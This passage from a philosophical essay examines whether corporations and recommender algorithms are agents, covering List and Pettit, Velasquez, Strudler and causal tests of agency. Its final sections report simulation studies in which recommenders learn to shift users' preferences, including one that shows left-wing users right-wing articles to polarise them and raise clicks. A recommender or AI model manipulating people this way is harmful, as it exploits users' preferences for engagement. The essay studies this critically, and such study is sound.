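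Finally, it could give up anonymity and let one person decide. List and Pettit think that many corporations do something like this by implicitly giving their directors authority to keep the company's views consistent. But if a chief executive settles every question alone, the company's judgements are hers, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the company has any of its own. Any support the theorem gives to group agency is therefore stronger for companies that combine several people's judgements.

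### How the group's view depends on its members'

One set of facts *supervenes* on another when the first cannot differ unless the second also differs. Under the premise-based rule, the company's judgements supervene on its managers' judgements, because the same votes always produce the same result. However, the company's judgement on the launch does not supervene on the managers' judgements about the launch alone.

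Suppose C decides the feature is unsafe as well as unappealing. A still supports the launch, and B and C still oppose it, but now only A thinks the feature is safe. The safety premise therefore fails, and the company drops a feature it would otherwise have launched.

List and Pettit later argued in *Group agency and supervenience* that if a group is to be rational, its judgement on a proposition can't generally be a function of its members' judgements on that proposition alone. List calls the dependence "holistic" because the group's view on one question may depend on what its members think about several others.

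The voting rule matters too. A rival company whose three managers think exactly as A, B and C do, but vote only on the conclusion, won't launch. So we can't predict what either company will do from its managers' opinions unless we also know how it makes decisions. Realists take this as evidence that we have to explain some of what groups do at the level of the group. An individualist can accept the example and say that a voting rule is just something people follow.

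### From separate judgements to agency

List and Pettit's wider account of group agency adds a further step. An agent has to keep its judgements reasonably consistent if it is to act on them. As List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues, a democratic group that does so on connected questions must sometimes depart from what most of its members think. The judgement that results can't simply be theirs, so it must belong to the group. (List uses this to argue that a group's blame can't always be divided among its members.)

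Critics reply that the members chose the rule, knew what it might lead to and can change it. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes a version of this reply from the philosopher Kirk Ludwig. On his account, each member starts with a preference but also intends to support whatever the agreed procedure selects. B opposed the launch but also intended to support the result, so she intentionally helps to bring the launch about.

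This seems a good explanation of why B works on the feature. It is less clear that it explains the company's judgement, since B can help launch the feature while still believing that it shouldn't be launched. Ludwig's defenders can say that the "company's judgement" only records what the managers agreed to treat as settled. The managers' ability to change the rule doesn't refute the realist either, because people can change how they make decisions and remain agents. But it does mean that the rule has force only until the people with the power to replace it do so.

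Moen (2021) argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* that members who foresee the effect of a rule will vote to get around it. Under the premise-based rule, B can block the launch by voting against a premise she believes, that the feature would raise use. The factory directors blocked a closure in the same way.

Now suppose the managers vote only on the conclusion, but B and C care most about which premises the company accepts. B wants it on record that the feature would raise use, and C wants it on record that the feature is safe. Both can get what they want by voting for a launch they oppose. Moen concludes that what members care about determines the result, whichever rule the group has adopted, and that the group therefore does not control its own judgements.

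Moen assumes that voters know how many of their colleagues support each proposition. In the first case B doesn't need to know this, since voting against a premise can never make a launch more likely. But she does need to be willing to lie, and a manager who gives a false forecast may have to defend it when the figures come in. List and Pettit suggest encouraging honesty through a culture in which colleagues approve of sincere votes and disapprove of strategic ones. Moen doubts that this would work, because colleagues would have to know one another's real opinions, and a majority that likes the result has little reason to complain about how it was reached. C, for example, would probably be glad that B had lied. Moen's argument is strong where people care a lot about the outcome and can hide what they think, but weaker for routine decisions, where they may have little to gain by lying.

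Another objection is that an inconsistent tally is not a mind. Realists can agree, since what they find mind-like is how a group notices and corrects inconsistencies. According to Moen, Pettit favours letting members discuss which of the contradictory results to give up. Moen describes this discussion as bargaining between individuals who each want the group to adopt a particular view.

A simpler objection to a fixed rule is that a spreadsheet could apply it. The managers could enter their votes, and the spreadsheet would show "launch" whenever both premises had a majority. Its results would always be consistent, but few people would say it had made a judgement. Consistency may be necessary for agency, but the theorem doesn't show that it is enough. To count as an agent, the company would also have to act on its conclusions and correct them when they prove wrong, as the bakery chain does.

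*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* draws its evidence from US Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the justices agreed on the ruling but no majority agreed on the reasons for it. The paper argues that if we really treated the Court as one rational agent, later judges should give its ruling and its stated reasons equal authority. The study used an AI model, GPT-5, to classify later citations of 14 such cases as positive, negative or neutral. The ruling got a more favourable reception than the lead opinion's reasoning in nine cases and a less favourable one in three, and the other two were ties.

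The paper presents this as support for individualism, but the typical difference was small. A stricter test, of whether rulings tend to do better than both competing lines of reasoning, was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.073). The Court is also an awkward test case, because the justices vote on who wins and aren't bound by majority votes on the premises. A realist could argue that the Court behaves less like a single agent in these cases because it has no procedure for making its reasons consistent. The result is therefore weak evidence about a company that has such a procedure.

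### Why List thinks AI systems need no such theorem

List also argues that some AI systems are agents distinct from the people who build and run them. He admits that he has no impossibility theorem for this, but he doesn't think he needs one. A group consists of its members, so its attitudes plausibly supervene on theirs, and one might suspect that they are nothing more than the members' attitudes. The voting results are meant to remove that suspicion. It doesn't arise in the same way for an AI system, because the people who design it and switch it on aren't parts of it. Their attitudes may causally influence its states, which is different from its states supervening on their attitudes.

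Two teams of engineers with the same intentions could release identical recommender algorithms in different countries. After a month of learning from different users, one might favour football clips and the other cookery videos, so the engineers' intentions alone don't determine what the feeds favour. This supports List's claim that an algorithm's states aren't simply its makers' attitudes. It doesn't show that the algorithm has beliefs or goals, because two rivers that engineers diverted for the same purpose can also cut different channels.

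## Philosophical arguments that only human beings act and value

The three managers can vote to launch their feature, but an engineer then has to release it. Individualists argue that everything people attribute to companies consists of what human beings like these decide, feel and do.

Individualists reject different parts of Pettit's argument for corporate responsibility, which has two premises: corporations are "conversable" agents (roughly, ones we can reason with and hold to their word), and conversable agents are fit subjects for praise and blame. Some critics reject the first premise and say that a company has no beliefs or goals. Others accept that it may have both and deny only that it can deserve blame. We can test each critic's argument by asking what it implies about recommender feeds, dogs and unusual human beings. An argument that excludes too many of them probably contains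 a mistake.

### Where an act originates

Velasquez (1983) argues in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* that moral responsibility for an act belongs to whoever originated it. To originate an act, someone must form the intention to bring it about, perhaps with other people's help, and carry it out by moving a body under her direct control. A person has this control over her arm, which she can raise without persuading anyone.

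Suppose a chemical company dumps waste in a river. A manager and a driver plan it, and the driver opens the valve. Their minds formed the intention and their bodies carried it out, so the act originates in them. The company has no body except its employees' bodies, which the employees control. In Velasquez's view, blaming the company therefore violates the principles that underlie blame and punishment. He also calls corporate responsibility a "dangerous organicism". Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) warn in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that if we regard a company as a whole person and its members as mere parts, we may feel entitled to sacrifice the members' interests to the company's.

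The usual reply is that carrying out a decision is different from making it. The engineer who releases the feature carries out the decision to launch, but she didn't make it, and two of the three managers who voted were against launching. List and Pettit compare a company to a sealed flask that cracks as the water in it boils. One molecule strikes the glass and cracks it, but because the water was boiling, another would have done so if that one hadn't. Similarly, a company's procedures may make an outcome likely regardless of which employee produces it.

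Unlike a molecule, though, the engineer can refuse, and then somebody has to find a more willing engineer. Velasquez can also accept that the person who carries out a decision often didn't make it, since his account already covers people who plan together. The reply defeats his argument only if the company's procedure itself makes decisions, rather than being a way for managers to make them.

*Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (Velasquez, 2003) argues against corporate agency. Velasquez says a core argument for it rests on the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. For example, a choir can fill a cathedral with sound although no single singer could, but it doesn't follow that the choir contains an extra singer. He also says that realists about corporate agency misunderstand "as-if" intentions, like those we ascribe to a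 lawn when we say it wants water.

The choir is an imperfect comparison because the managers' judgements don't add up as voices do. The company launches a feature that most of its managers oppose, so Velasquez would have to say that the managers together decided on something most of them thought was a mistake. That sounds odd, but friends who toss a coin to choose a restaurant can also end up deciding on one that most of them oppose, and we don't think that the coin or the group has a mind.

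A dog passes Velasquez's test for originating an act, since it has aims and moves its own body, so he needs some other reason not to blame it. A paralysed woman who steers a wheelchair through a brain implant is a harder case for the test, because she plainly acts though no part of her body moves. Velasquez could count the wheelchair as part of her body because she controls it directly. But then a body would not have to be flesh, and the objection to a company's agency would be that it acts through people with wills of their own.

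Bhargava and Velasquez define an AI agent as a human-made device that perceives its surroundings and makes its own decisions about what to do in them. Unlike a company, it isn't made up of human agents and doesn't have to act through them. They therefore think it may be easier to argue directly that AI agents are responsible than to argue from the example of companies. They don't claim that any AI system is in fact responsible, but Velasquez, one of the main critics of corporate responsibility, thinks that much of the case against companies doesn't apply to machines. If a feed's apparent goals are only as-if goals, the reason would have to be how the feed works.

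### Consciousness and guilt

A company can publish an apology, but it doesn't feel sorry. If caring about something requires feeling, a company can promote values such as honesty or safety, but it can't care about them or endorse them.

Leffler, in *Zombies Incorporated*, compares companies to the zombies of philosophy, imaginary beings that are physically just like people but have no experiences. A zombie would say "ouch" when it stubbed its toe but feel no pain. Leffler accepts that companies have states that function like beliefs and desires. But he holds that a state is only truly mental if its owner could experience it, as someone can become aware of an unconscious fear. Since companies probably can't experience anything, he concludes that they only mimic having minds.

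He also has a moral argument, which concerns what he calls standard agents, meaning those with the same type of psychology as human beings:

1. If something is a standard agent, we owe it an important type of moral concern.
2. We don't owe companies that type of concern.
3. So companies are not standard agents.

Leffler supports the second premise with examples. In one, a president has to settle a wage dispute in which workers want a 5% rise and their employers want to invest the money instead. Her advisers tell her that both outcomes would satisfy desires equally, and that nothing else important depends on the choice. Leffler thinks it obvious that the workers' desires should count for more. In another example, it is permissible for a government to close a coal company that pollutes more than its share and spreads misinformation about the climate, but not to kill a motorist who has done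 as much damage.

List could accept this whole argument. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, he too doubts that existing companies have experiences, though he thinks a sufficiently complex group might. He still counts companies as agents because his definition of agency doesn't mention experience. The president's choice suggests that companies have no welfare that matters as ours does, but something can have goals without such welfare. To show that companies have no beliefs or desires, Leffler has to rely on his claim that mental states must be things we can experience. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reject that claim.

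A few philosophers think companies might have experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if consciousness depends only on how matter is organised, the United States is probably conscious. Stephanie Collins suggests that a company can feel moral emotions through its members. Leffler replies that the members, not the company, feel them, and that if companies really felt shame or fear, we ought to worry more about punishing them harshly. Bryce Huebner offers a physical reason for doubt, which is that experience may need much faster and richer connections than people have with one another.

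Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have the functional equivalent of guilt, a state that does what guilt does in a person, without any feeling. Guilt typically leads someone to admit a wrong, try to repair it and behave differently. Suppose a bakery chain discovers that it has sold bread without listing nuts on the label. It announces the mistake before anyone complains, compensates the customers who fell ill, and a year later turns down a cheaper supplier whose records are unreliable. If it did these things because its procedures treated the mislabelling as a wrong, it has something that works like guilt. A chain that apologised only after a journalist rang, and stopped checking labels once the story died down, probably doesn't.

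Many people will feel that even the better-behaved chain only acts as if it had values, because it feels nothing. A person can endorse a value without feeling anything at the time. A surgeon might be so worn out that she no longer feels anything about her mistakes, but still report them, explain them to the families and change how she operates. It would be harsh to say that she no longer values her patients' safety. But her case doesn't show that a company, which has never been able to feel, could endorse a value.

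Leffler says his argument leaves the moral agency of companies "mostly untouched". Companies might have functional versions of whatever abilities responsibility requires, though he suspects that many don't. He thinks we often have good reason to blame those companies anyway, as we may tell off a small child who couldn't resist a sweet, and he calls this "bluffing". If enough people blame a company that has no way of reviewing its past conduct, its managers may set up an office to review it, and the company will then behave more like a moral agent.

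If beliefs and desires require the possibility of experience, a recommender algorithm has none unless it is conscious, and a dog is more likely than Volkswagen to have them. If a moral agent need only be able to feel guilt, dogs probably don't qualify, but neither would a human psychopath who has never felt guilty about anything. A critic who uses this test must be willing to excuse the psychopath from moral responsibility too.

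### Ends that come from someone else

A company might have goals, and even something like guilt, but still lack the control over itself that would make blame fair. Bhargava and Velasquez quote the Finnish philosopher Pekka Mäkelä, who wrote in 2007 that collective agents are "too much at the mercy of their constitutive individual members" to be responsible in their own right. Mäkelä and Raul Hakli later extended the argument to robots. They argue that neither groups nor robots have the self-control that responsibility requires, because a group's ends come from its members and a robot's from its engineers. If someone secretly rewired a gentle man's brain overnight so that he enjoyed cruelty, we would hesitate to blame him for what he did the next morning. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is always in his position, however sophisticated it is.

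David Rönnegard also relies heavily on autonomy in his book against corporate moral agency, *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015). He credits Velasquez with showing that companies can't form intentions or act, but thinks there is a simpler refutation. Even if companies had intentions, he argues, those intentions wouldn't be autonomous, as a moral agent's must be. Salviato likewise argues in a doctoral thesis that companies lack the autonomy to be blameworthy, but allows that treating them as morally responsible can be useful.

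Bhargava and Velasquez turn the point about control into a dilemma. If some of Ford's employees were to blame for the Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank, then Ford did only what its members made it do, and we should excuse it as we would a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls. If none of the employees was to blame, we still can't conclude that Ford was, because we would first have to show that Ford did anything. Even if a company had all the right mental states, those states might have no connection to what happened, and the company would be what Bhargava and Velasquez call "a sort of corporation in a vat".

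The comparison with the neuroscientist is doubtful because he is a different person from his victim, whereas Ford's managers are part of Ford. If Ford consists of its members, nobody outside it forced it to do anything. But if Ford is separate enough from its members that they could force it to act, then it begins to look like an agent itself. The comparison would fit better if a parent company ordered a subsidiary to hide a defect.

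A company's behaviour also doesn't always change when its members' beliefs do. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that if a racist programmer writes a loan algorithm and later gives up his racist beliefs, the algorithm will go on rejecting the same people. A racist lender's behaviour, they say, would change if everyone who worked there gave up such beliefs. It probably would eventually. But the staff might go on using an old map of "risky" neighbourhoods because nobody remembers who drew it or why, much as the engineering firm's staff inspect every bridge twice although most of them think once is enough.

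A more general difficulty is that nobody chooses their first goals, which children get from their genes, parents and teachers. Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why a normal upbringing is compatible with responsibility while engineering isn't. The obvious answer is that most adults can examine what they learned and drop some of it. A company can do something similar when its directors review its aims and vote to change them, though an individualist will say that the directors did the reviewing. A recommender feed may learn that a teenager watches videos about loneliness to the end, but it can't decide that watch time is the wrong thing to increase. The argument from autonomy is therefore stronger against feeds than against companies. It also excludes young children, which seems right, and perhaps an adult who grew up in a closed sect and never had a chance to question its teaching. But the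 argument doesn't show that any of them lacks goals, because goals can come from somebody else.

*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations*, an article in the journal *ephemera*, compares a company with a built-in code of ethics to a robot that engineers have programmed never to break moral rules. We can use the rules to predict what the robot will do, but they don't prescribe what it ought to do, since it can't do anything else. We might well prefer to be around such robots, but they wouldn't be moral agents.

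The same article holds that a moral agent must be a person, and it takes the conditions for personhood from Dennett. A person must be able to see others as having beliefs and goals, use language, and be conscious of itself. The article holds that companies easily fail these tests. That seems too quick, because companies study what their rivals believe and make commitments in words, so only the last condition clearly counts against them. The language condition also excludes babies and some severely disabled adults. Hardly anyone would blame a baby, but many people would be reluctant to say that it isn't a person.

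### Who belongs to the company

In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) is willing to grant realists that some groups have beliefs and intentions and are moral agents distinct from their members. But he denies that a large business corporation is such a group.

Strudler's main example is Volkswagen, whose engineers, directed by managers, developed devices that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and made it look cleaner than it was. He asks which people made up the group agent, if one was responsible. If it was only the managers, he argues, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing once we have blamed them. If it was more than the managers, it must also include the people who fitted windscreens and served lunch, most of whom knew nothing about the fraud.

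Strudler compares Volkswagen's workers to the crew of a captured ship. Three pirates enslave the crew, agree among themselves to sail south, and turn the wheel while the crew are scrubbing the deck. The pirates may form a group agent, but the crew are no more part of it than the prisoners in the brig are. Volkswagen's workers, unlike the crew, are free to leave, but Strudler argues that they too had no say in the decision.

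He then looks for something that could make ordinary workers part of the company's agency, and tests three proposals:

| Whose proposal | What joins workers to the company | Strudler's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit | They commit themselves to the authority of its leaders | An electrician agrees to do wiring jobs, not to support whatever the executives decide |
| French | They are employees with a place in its decision structure | If Volkswagen fires a gardener and hires him back as a contractor, he trims the same trees on the same orders |
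| Michael Bratman, a philosopher of shared action | They cooperate with its rules, if only to get paid | So does the contractor |

Pettit counts even reluctant workers as members if they knowingly go along with what the group asks. Strudler imagines a reluctant worker at a weapons firm who protests publicly against it and stays because she needs the money. He thinks she has authorised nothing. Pettit could agree that she didn't authorise the sale of any particular weapon and still count her as a member, because she helps to carry out the firm's plans. But a gardener working for the firm as a contractor helps too, so it remains unclear who belongs to the company.

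Unclear boundaries don't prove that there is no agent, however, and not every part of an agent has to help it decide. When a woman turns south, her hair goes with her, although it played no part in the decision. (Unlike hair, workers may be hurt when the whole is blamed.) Strudler's claim that blaming Volkswagen would be redundant is also weaker than it looks. He assumes that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject. If so, blaming the managers as a group is different from blaming each of them, and people who say "Volkswagen lied" may be referring loosely to that group.

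A narrower version of Strudler's argument survives, in which the agent may be much smaller than the company. When the teenager's mother says that TikTok wants her daughter to keep watching, he could accept that some group of its executives and engineers wants this, but he would deny that the agent includes the receptionist. His argument doesn't apply to dogs or individual human beings, or to a feed, since a feed has no members.

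Strudler concludes that prosecutors should stop bringing criminal charges against corporations. In his view, only someone who deserves blame can commit a crime, and a corporation can't deserve blame because it isn't a moral agent. He thinks prosecutors should instead pursue the people and groups within the company that did wrong. He would still let victims collect from the company's funds, arguing that shareholders accept some risk of paying for their managers' wrongs, though he admits he doesn't fully defend this point. He also rejects convicting a company when nobody can identify the culprits. Convicting Volkswagen, he argues, condemns the company or its whole workforce when only a small minority did anything wrong. Strudler once defended the opposite view with the legal scholar William Laufer. He now renounces it but says he hasn't persuaded Laufer to do so.

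### Whether groups exist at all

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, goes further and argues that List and Pettit give us no good reason to believe in group agents of any kind. She bases her alternative on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. People who run to the same shelter in a storm each have their own goal, whereas hunters who agree to chase an antelope share a goal, and each knows his own role and his partner's. In larger societies, shared customs let strangers coordinate without first making an agreement. Spiegel says that individuals align their intentions at every stage, and that we can describe the result without supposing that a further being exists.

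She accepts that speaking of what a group wants is often simpler, but denies that this is evidence that such wants exist. We can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, although physicists can in principle explain both by the motion of particles. She expects that researchers will increasingly be able to explain group behaviour through individuals in the same way, perhaps with the help of AI. The comparison is risky for her, because physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles don't conclude that gases have no temperature. A realist could say that explaining a company's goals through its members likewise wouldn't show that the company has none.

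Spiegel also thinks that List and Pettit misread the voting results. They infer that a group needs a mind of its own to restore consistency when majority votes contradict one another. She would say that the members have not yet formed a united group. The members can relax one of the conditions on the voting rule or accept some outcome, and either way individuals accept the result. She holds that even the most minimal group requires every member to share, at least implicitly, the intention to belong to it. This is hard to believe of large companies, since workers like Strudler's, who turn up only for the wages, may have no wish to belong to Volkswagen.

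List and Pettit also argue that without group agents, we could not hold anyone responsible for certain wrongs. Spiegel's example is the fine of about five billion dollars that the US consumer-protection authority imposed on Facebook for violating users' privacy. She replies that the fine shows how our legal practice works, not that Facebook is an agent. The fine ultimately falls on individuals, who may include an employee who knew nothing about the violations and loses his job when profits drop.

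An obvious objection to Spiegel is that her reasoning would also rule out human minds, since a person consists of neurons. She answers that we have independent signs that human minds exist and none that group minds do. If those signs are our own experiences, her case depends on the argument from consciousness, and a functionalist who rejects that argument can reject hers too. Most of her argument doesn't apply to a feed, because a feed isn't a group. But if we should believe in a mind only where there is some sign of experience, a feed's predictions and targets wouldn't be enough reason to believe it has one.

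## Definitions, models and simulations of goals in recommender algorithms

Under definitions of agency that don't require experience, whether a feed is an agent depends on how it works, specifically on what its predictions and targets do.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

When someone opens a social media app, the software has to choose a few posts out of millions. In simplified form, it works like this:

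1. It gathers a few hundred candidates, such as posts from accounts she follows and posts that similar people liked.
2. For each candidate, it predicts how likely she is to respond in various ways, such as liking it or commenting on it.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In symbols, score = Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of response i and wᵢ is the weight that the company gives to that response.
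4. It sorts the candidates by score and shows her the highest.
5. It logs what she does.
6. Every so often, it retrains the predictor on the new logs, so what she does today affects what she sees later.

Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024) that recommenders, unlike search engines, often work without a query. Recommenders therefore have to infer what a person wants, mostly from what that person and others did before.

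Suppose two posts compete for the top place. Post A is a photo of a neighbour's new puppy. Post B says the council is about to ban wood stoves.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 15 | Score with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (puppy) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| B (stoves) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 |

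If a comment counts for fifteen times as much as a like, the stove post ranks first, scoring 0.49 to the puppy post's 0.25. The puppy post ranks first, by 0.11 to 0.07, if comments and likes count the same. The two posts tie at 0.13 when a comment counts for three times as much, and the stove post ranks first at any higher weight.

The software makes the same predictions about a person in both cases, so a manager can move the feed from posts that people like to posts that they argue about by changing one number.

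Besides setting the weights, somebody chose which responses the software predicts. If it doesn't predict whether the teenager will regret tomorrow that she stayed up, no choice of weights can take that regret into account.

### Are predictions beliefs and weights goals?

The software's predictions are good candidates for the beliefs that List's definition of an agent requires. If the software gives a type of post a 3% chance of getting a comment and only 0.1% of those posts get one, it has misrepresented its users, much as Pettit's robot misrepresents a photograph of a fallen bottle. The feed also acts, at least in the sense that it changes what is on people's screens.

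It is less clear that the weights are goals. Pettit's robot keeps working until the bottle is upright, but a ranker computes its scores, sorts the posts and stops. If nobody comments on the stove post, the ranker doesn't try another way to get comments. Similarly, a school might rank applicants by adding up their exam marks and counting mathematics twice. The head teacher who wrote the formula may want good mathematicians, but nobody thinks that the formula itself wants them.

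List's examples of AI range from driverless cars to sophisticated vending machines, which have much less autonomy. A feed is hard to place on this scale because choosing one clip for one person hardly matters, but the feed makes such choices for millions of people without anyone approving them. List's definition doesn't specify how large a role a number in a formula must play to count as a goal.

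### A causal test of agency

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, propose a more exact standard in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this standard, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

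Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

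If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. If the experimenter instead keeps the original cheese placement but makes the ice so slippery that p = 0.25, the mouse should also learn to choose left, so that it slides right.

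Such experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If its chance of finding cheese no longer depended on where it ended up, it would stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. An experimenter changes how each part of a system works, one part at a time, and records which other parts adapt. The algorithm then infers which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best available choice. Companies and feeds rarely do, so the proof supports the idea behind the test more than it supports any conclusion about a working feed.

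If an update ruins the sound on a feed's football clips, and people who used to watch them now close the app, a ranker with fixed predictions and weights will keep recommending football. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about a thermostat, which wouldn't adapt if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room.

If the company retrains the ranker every day, the new logs will record people leaving, the predicted watch time for football will fall, and the feed will show less football. The ranker and its retraining loop together therefore pass the test, but only for effects that the predictions cover. Suppose instead that the sound works, but people who watch many football clips get bored with the app and delete it a month later. A ranker that predicts only tonight's watch time will keep recommending football. Reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for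 the results of its actions, could do better if the reward depended on long-term use.

| | Football clips make people leave at once | Football clips hold people tonight, but they delete the app next month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranker | Keeps showing them | Keeps showing them |
| Ranker retrained daily to predict tonight's watch time | Shows fewer | Keeps showing them |
| Ranker still in training, by reinforcement learning on long-term use | Shows fewer | Shows fewer, if training picks up the connection |

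A ranker trained by reinforcement learning belongs in the top row once its training stops. Kenton and colleagues argue that such a system generally isn't an agent by itself, and that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

It isn't always clear which row a system belongs in. A fixed ranker may use the last hour's viewing as an input, so if the teenager starts skipping football, it will show her less of it, although the rule that turns viewing into recommendations hasn't changed. Whether the ranker has adapted depends on what we count as part of the rule and what we count as information the rule uses.

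The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. For example, watch time may look like the final goal in a model of TikTok that omits advertising revenue, but may turn out to be only a means once revenue is included.

The test can reveal influence that a design seems to rule out. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, had earlier proposed with other colleagues that engineers reward a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a model of the user's original opinions. The recommender would then seem to gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on the data used to build the model. Engineers commonly use past users' clicks, which partly reflect how people react to what a recommender shows them. The recommender's behaviour would then still adapt to how content changes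 people, and Kenton and colleagues would say that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

### Simulations in which recommenders change their users

A recommender can increase engagement by finding better videos or by changing people to be easier to please. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups used simulated users to study when a learning algorithm would change people.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied software that was supposed to be short-sighted. A recommender might predict clicks more accurately if it drove away the users who are hardest to predict, but it can't learn this if its training never takes later effects into account. They asked whether a change in the training method could expose such an incentive. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its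 current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program trained only on its current reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did. Population-based training runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When this was added, programs in large populations often learned to cooperate, although the rewards had not changed. One likely reason is that copies that had cooperated earlier were now scoring better, so fewer of them were replaced.

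The researchers also built a simple news recommender. They assumed that showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic, and that people use the service more if the top article interests them. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. In these runs, the audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. But population-based training produced extra change only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Moving the recommenders between separate copies of the simulated audience, a remedy that had worked in the game, didn't work here.

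Krueger and colleagues showed in a simulation that two recommenders with the same measure of success can affect users differently because of how engineers trained them. They built the changes in interests into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show that news articles change real people.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender to look further ahead. It made 30 recommendations in a row to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Based on studies of polarisation, the researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people keener on their own side's articles. They capped the chance of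 a click at 75%.

They trained the recommender on five kinds of user with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. They then ran it 10,000 times on each kind of user. With left-wing users, it used most of the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, even though a strongly left-wing user was at first four times as likely to click on a left-wing one. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It mostly showed centrists, whom it had no way to polarise, what they already preferred.

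This looks like a plan to change people. Kasirzadeh and Evans define "user tampering" in a way that resembles Kenton's test: a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences. There, showing right-wing articles to someone already known to be left-wing would only lose clicks. But a much cruder strategy of recommending at random for a third of the session, then sticking to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. The recommender therefore didn't need to polarise people to do well, although the researchers got the same result each time they retrained it.

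Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to measure unwanted influence. They compare the preferences that a user develops with those she would have developed in conditions they consider safe, for instance if the recommender had shown her items at random. Let xₜ describe the item she chooses at time t, uₜ her preferences at that time, and vₜ the preferences she would have had in the safe conditions. The distance between the two is

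D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

where E means the average over what might happen. D is large if she enjoys what she watches mainly because the recommender has changed her tastes. If the teenager now values a video about loneliness at 0.9, and would otherwise have valued it at 0.3, that video adds 0.6 to the total.

In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot. A short-sighted recommender did this too, but less strongly. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one that they had penalised for shifting preferences. The penalised recommender's result is unsurprising, since they had trained it to avoid such shifts. The short-sighted recommender's result shows that a feed can change what people want without having the goal of doing so. Evidence that a real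 feed had changed its users' tastes therefore wouldn't show that it had that goal.

These simulations are evidence of what recommenders can learn when people change in the ways the researchers assumed. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice. They also described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with work at YouTube and Meta. However, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, wrote in an earlier version of their article that recommenders still struggled with long-term outcomes. They added that services funded by advertising often use one recommender for content and another for ads, with different objectives. Such a feed might not have a single goal.

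### Where a feed's values come from

Even if a feed reliably promotes watch time, people can disagree about whether watch time is one of its values and who gave it that value. Stray and colleagues define values as what a person or group considers important in life. On that definition, only people have values, and a feed can at most serve people's values.

They list about thirty values that a recommender might serve, from privacy to awe. The list draws on earlier compilations and a workshop whose participants were almost all based in the US. Many of the values conflict. For example, letting people say whatever they like on a platform may make others feel threatened. The weights in a ranking formula settle some of these conflicts, whether or not anybody at the company has discussed them. A company that gives comments a weight of 15 favours users who enjoy arguing over users who prefer to avoid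 arguments.

Philosophers who say that artefacts embody values have to explain which of the makers' choices count. The strict definition van de Poel discusses includes only what the designers intended, so if the manager who chose the weight of 15 wanted friendly conversation, quarrelling isn't one of the feed's values.

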